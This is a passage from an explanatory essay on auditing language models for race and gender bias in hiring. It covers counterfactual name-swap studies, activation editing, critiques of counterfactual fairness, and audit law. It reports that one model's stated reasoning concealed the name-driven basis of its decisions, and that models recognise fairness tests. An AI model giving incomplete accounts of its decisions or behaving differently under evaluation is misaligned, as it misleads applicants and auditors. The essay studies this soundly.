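| Gemma-2 27B | 95.2 | 79.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

In the simple setting the race gaps were tiny, although GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points. With the details about Meta, every model favoured Black candidates, most by a wide margin. The preference persisted when Karvonen and Marks cut the passages about diversity from Meta's description, and it also appeared with a description of Palantir and a job in Texas.

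None of the instructions worked reliably. The emphatic warning held Mistral's race gap to 4.1 points, while the other three left gaps of 13 to 15. But with Gemini, the same warning left a gap of 10.8 points, twice as large as the gap with the advice about hidden assumptions. Karvonen and Marks list no results without an instruction, so it is also unclear how much the instructions contributed to the good results in the simple setting.

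The models' stated reasons did not reveal the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signals changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams", saying that her government experience would transfer to a technology company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, and gave his mostly government experience as one reason. An applicant who received either explanation would have no reason to doubt it, since only a comparison of the two shows that it is incomplete.

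### Why a model can pass in one setting and fail in another

Part of the answer is that a name can only change a close decision. Suppose a model gives each résumé a score $s$ and accepts it if the score exceeds a threshold $t$, and suppose a Black-sounding name adds a small amount $\delta$. The name then changes the decision only for résumés just below the threshold, so

$$\text{gap} = \Pr(t - \delta < s \leq t) \approx \delta\, p(t),$$

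where $p(t)$ is the density of scores at the threshold. If a model accepts 95% of candidates, few résumés are near the threshold and the gap will be small even if the model does react to names. A stricter prompt moves the threshold into the middle of the pool, where the same reaction changes many more decisions.

This also casts doubt on an apparent remedy. When Karvonen and Marks asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, Gemini's race gap in the Meta setting almost vanished. But Gemini also accepted 87% of candidates instead of 49%. Once the prompt demanded the top 10%, its gap returned to about 7 points. (GPT-4o favoured Black candidates by nearly 4 points even with reasoning and no such demand, although Karvonen and Marks describe that setting as free of measurable bias.)

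If scores follow a bell curve, the threshold can explain only part of the growth in the race gaps, and the extra text must also have made the models react more strongly to the names. The drop in Mistral's acceptance rate from 87% to 40% would make the density of scores at the threshold about 1.8 times as high, but its race gap grew about sixfold. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the density would rise by half, but the gap grew almost eightfold.

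*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of a job advertisement can reverse the direction of racial bias. Non-White candidates had an advantage over White candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and a disadvantage when it used language about cultural fit. An employer who tests a model with one advertisement therefore learns little about how the model will treat applicants for a job advertised in different words.

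### Removing race and gender from the activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the model. As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Concepts such as gender often correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. The method, affine concept editing, neutralises that direction:

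1. Give the model short artificial texts that differ in race or gender, and record its activations.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activation for one group from the average for the other. After dividing by the usual spread of each number and rescaling the result to length 1, this gives a direction $u$.
3. Find the midpoint $b$ between the two groups' average positions along $u$.
4. When the model later reads a résumé, move every activation $v$ to the midpoint:

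$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u.$$

Suppose texts about White people average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 1. The edit then sets every candidate's position along that direction to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Karvonen and Marks apply this edit at every layer, for race and gender together.

Unlike augmentation, this method uses the matched texts to locate what the model should ignore, without training the model on them. Such methods also suit organisations that cannot retrain a large model. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, which looks for remedies of this kind, finds that naively applying counterfactual data augmentation at test time fails to meet fairness requirements for individuals.

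The edit reduced the average race gap in the Meta setting to 0.6 points or less in all four open models, although the directions came from artificial texts rather than résumés. It also reduced the gap when the résumés had no names. For this test, Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White one, such as Emory. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured the candidates from Black colleges by 7.6 points before the edit, and those from mostly White colleges by 1.0 and 2.1 points after it.

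Those averages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With single instructions, Mistral's race gap after the edit ranged from 3.2 points in favour of White candidates to 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates. The largest remaining gap was 5.4 points in favour of women, for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks say that the bias always stayed below 2.5%, but that is true only of the averages.

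The edit can also change acceptance rates in ways that have little to do with closing the gap between groups. In Mistral, the rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, close to the rate for White candidates, which did not change. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose from at most 59% to about 67%. That model also lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the others lost between 0.1 and 1.1. An employer who uses a commercial model through its maker's interface usually cannot make the edit, because it requires access to the model's activations.

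### Audits of newer models

The direction of the bias that Karvonen and Marks found seems fairly recent. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in a distinctively Black or White name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. The other 13, all released in 2024 or later, either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that significantly favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

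Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later efforts to align models with human values first overcorrected the bias and then moved the models towards neutrality. The results fit this explanation, but the audit included only one model from 2023 and did not examine how developers trained any of the models.

Their counts also show how much an average gap can hide. GPT-3.5 accepted only the White name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The gap is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

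$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.12\%.$$

The decision changed in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it changed in 3,643 pairs, or 15.2%. That is five times the gap, because most of the changes cancelled out. A model could have no gap and still decide many applications by the name. Some of these changes may not be reactions to race, since a model may respond to a particular first name or surname for another reason.

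Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no differences between groups. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on profiles of job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four profiles. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In the yes-or-no decisions, the difference between Black and White names was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

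To check that the test could detect bias, the researchers added artificial biases to the medical rankings. They recovered the large ones well but could not distinguish the smallest from zero. The hiring rankings rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study found in decisions about charitable aid. The loan and patient rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

The models accepted 56% of the job applicants, which left plenty of room for names to affect the decisions, unlike in Karvonen and Marks's simple setting. But Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without pages about company culture, and only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, so their result doesn't show that the same models would pass in the setting where earlier ones failed.

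Another difficulty is that models recognise the test. When four profiles differed only in the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The results were the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. A tie in such a test is therefore uninformative, since identical qualifications would justify it anyway. Vohra and Ravikiran relied instead on rankings of candidates who also differed in quality, which the models described as fairness tests only 2% of the time.

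A candidate's position in the list mattered about as much as the largest demographic difference, or more. Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly misread a smaller test with reworded instructions, in which Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. Those names had been on weaker applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

Other audits from 2026 still find bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting. Instructing the models to be fair did not solve this, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. Removing names may not work for richer résumés, however. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews research reporting that models can infer demographic traits from the prose of résumés without names.

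The bias can also differ between two decisions about the same person. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them. Keita and colleagues asked five models, some of them several years old, to estimate salaries for 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés. Every model's estimates were higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8%.

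However, their versions differed in wording as well as name. Men's résumés contained words such as "decisive" and women's contained words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The "male" wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Much of the apparent effect of gender therefore came from adjectives that the researchers had added, which an employer might take as information about the candidate.

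### Whether a changed name changes a person's race

All these audits treat race or gender as something a researcher can change while everything else stays the same. Courts have reasoned similarly. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a ruling that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that definitions of algorithmic fairness, including Kusner and colleagues', rely on the same idea.

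In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. In her account, social meanings and practices make up the category of race, so it cannot be exchanged while the rest of a person stays the same. A test that holds schools, neighbourhoods and work history fixed therefore leaves out much of what race is. She also argues that "discrimination" both describes an act and condemns it. Deciding whether an act is discriminatory requires an account of what the racial categories mean and a moral theory of what fairness requires, and a measured difference cannot provide either.

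A common reply is that an experiment changes only what the decision-maker perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) also question this reply. They observe that researchers usually define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, then equate it with discrimination in the legal sense. But someone who reads a name as Black may also form an impression of the applicant's schooling or family income, and it is not obvious which of these impressions count as perceiving race. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* also doubts that any intervention could change race alone, but is dissatisfied with giving up causal methods.

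A narrower and more convincing reply is that we can test whether a model's answer changes when "Todd Baker" becomes "Tamika Williams" without assuming that the two résumés describe one person with two races. This test is easier to run on a model than on an employer, who would notice two applications that were identical except for the name. If the model's answer changes, the name affected it in a way that the qualifications cannot justify.

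Anyone who gives this reply must give up any claim about race as a whole, including its effects on a candidate's schools and jobs. The test also doesn't separate race from class. Karvonen and Marks take the success of their edit on college affiliations as evidence that the models were inferring race. But they derived the race direction partly from names, so it may also contain whatever the names suggest about class.

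Gao and colleagues regard a preference for Black names as no better than a preference for White ones, because both violate equal treatment. Someone who thinks a good record means more from an applicant who faced greater obstacles could disagree. This disagreement is moral, so another matched-pair test would not settle it.

### What a certificate could cover

Passing the test shows that a model treats the tested names alike in one prompt and for one kind of decision. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that approval in one format does not carry over to others. An employer would need to run the test with its real job advertisements, instructions and acceptance rate, and repeat it when any of them changed. The report should include the average gap, the share of decisions that changed, and results from tests with planted biases to show how small a difference the test could have detected.

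A model that does perfectly on a name-changing test could still have biases that do not depend on names. In 2026, researchers from Stanford and elsewhere published a study of 4 million applications screened by one vendor, pymetrics, which assesses applicants through games. A co-author told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that behaviour in the games may be a proxy for race, though she stressed that this was a guess. If she is right, changing names would not reveal the problem, which the researchers found by comparing real selection rates.

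### What the rules require

New York City's Local Law 144 requires such a comparison. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Under the final rule from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides it by the highest group's rate:

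$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{\text{selection rate}_g}{\max_h\, \text{selection rate}_h}.$$

Under the four-fifths rule, American employment law often treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The ratio measures group fairness, like the measures in the theorems on faces and census data. It doesn't account for qualifications, so a low ratio may reflect differences between the applicants, and a tool with a high ratio may still be influenced by names.

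Karvonen and Marks's results show that the two measures can lead to very different conclusions about a model. With the short legal reminder, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 52.9% of White candidates and 64.2% of Black candidates with the same résumés. The gap is 11 points, but the ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. When GPT-4o had to choose the top 10% and explain its reasoning, it accepted 6.3% of White candidates and 12.6% of Black candidates with one of the instructions. The gap is only 6 points, but the ratio is 0.50, which fails the rule.

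Ratios also depend on which decisions the auditor combines. Suppose two groups each send 100 applications for warehouse jobs and 100 for finance jobs. If a tool selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B for the warehouse jobs, and the reverse for the finance jobs, each job has a ratio of 0.67, but the pooled ratio is 1. The pymetrics study found a similar pattern. According to Stanford HAI, the vendor's recommendations showed no adverse impact when the researchers pooled them, but they did for many individual positions. According to HCAMag's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for a position where the tool disadvantaged their group. New York's guidance appears to tell auditors to pool positions and employers, according to a passage from the study reported by Fortune (2026).

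Other rules are less specific about the test. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing important evidence in discrimination cases, according to Manatt's *AI-Assisted Hiring Faces a New Compliance Landscape in 2026*. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before that law took effect, with one that starts in January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

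None of these rules specifically requires a matched-pair test. The clearest recommendation comes from voluntary guidance, *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026), which advises organisations to look for unintended bias with methods that include counterfactual testing. Gray and Rice wrote it for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, with contributions from experts at LinkedIn, Workday and two other companies that sell hiring or personnel software.
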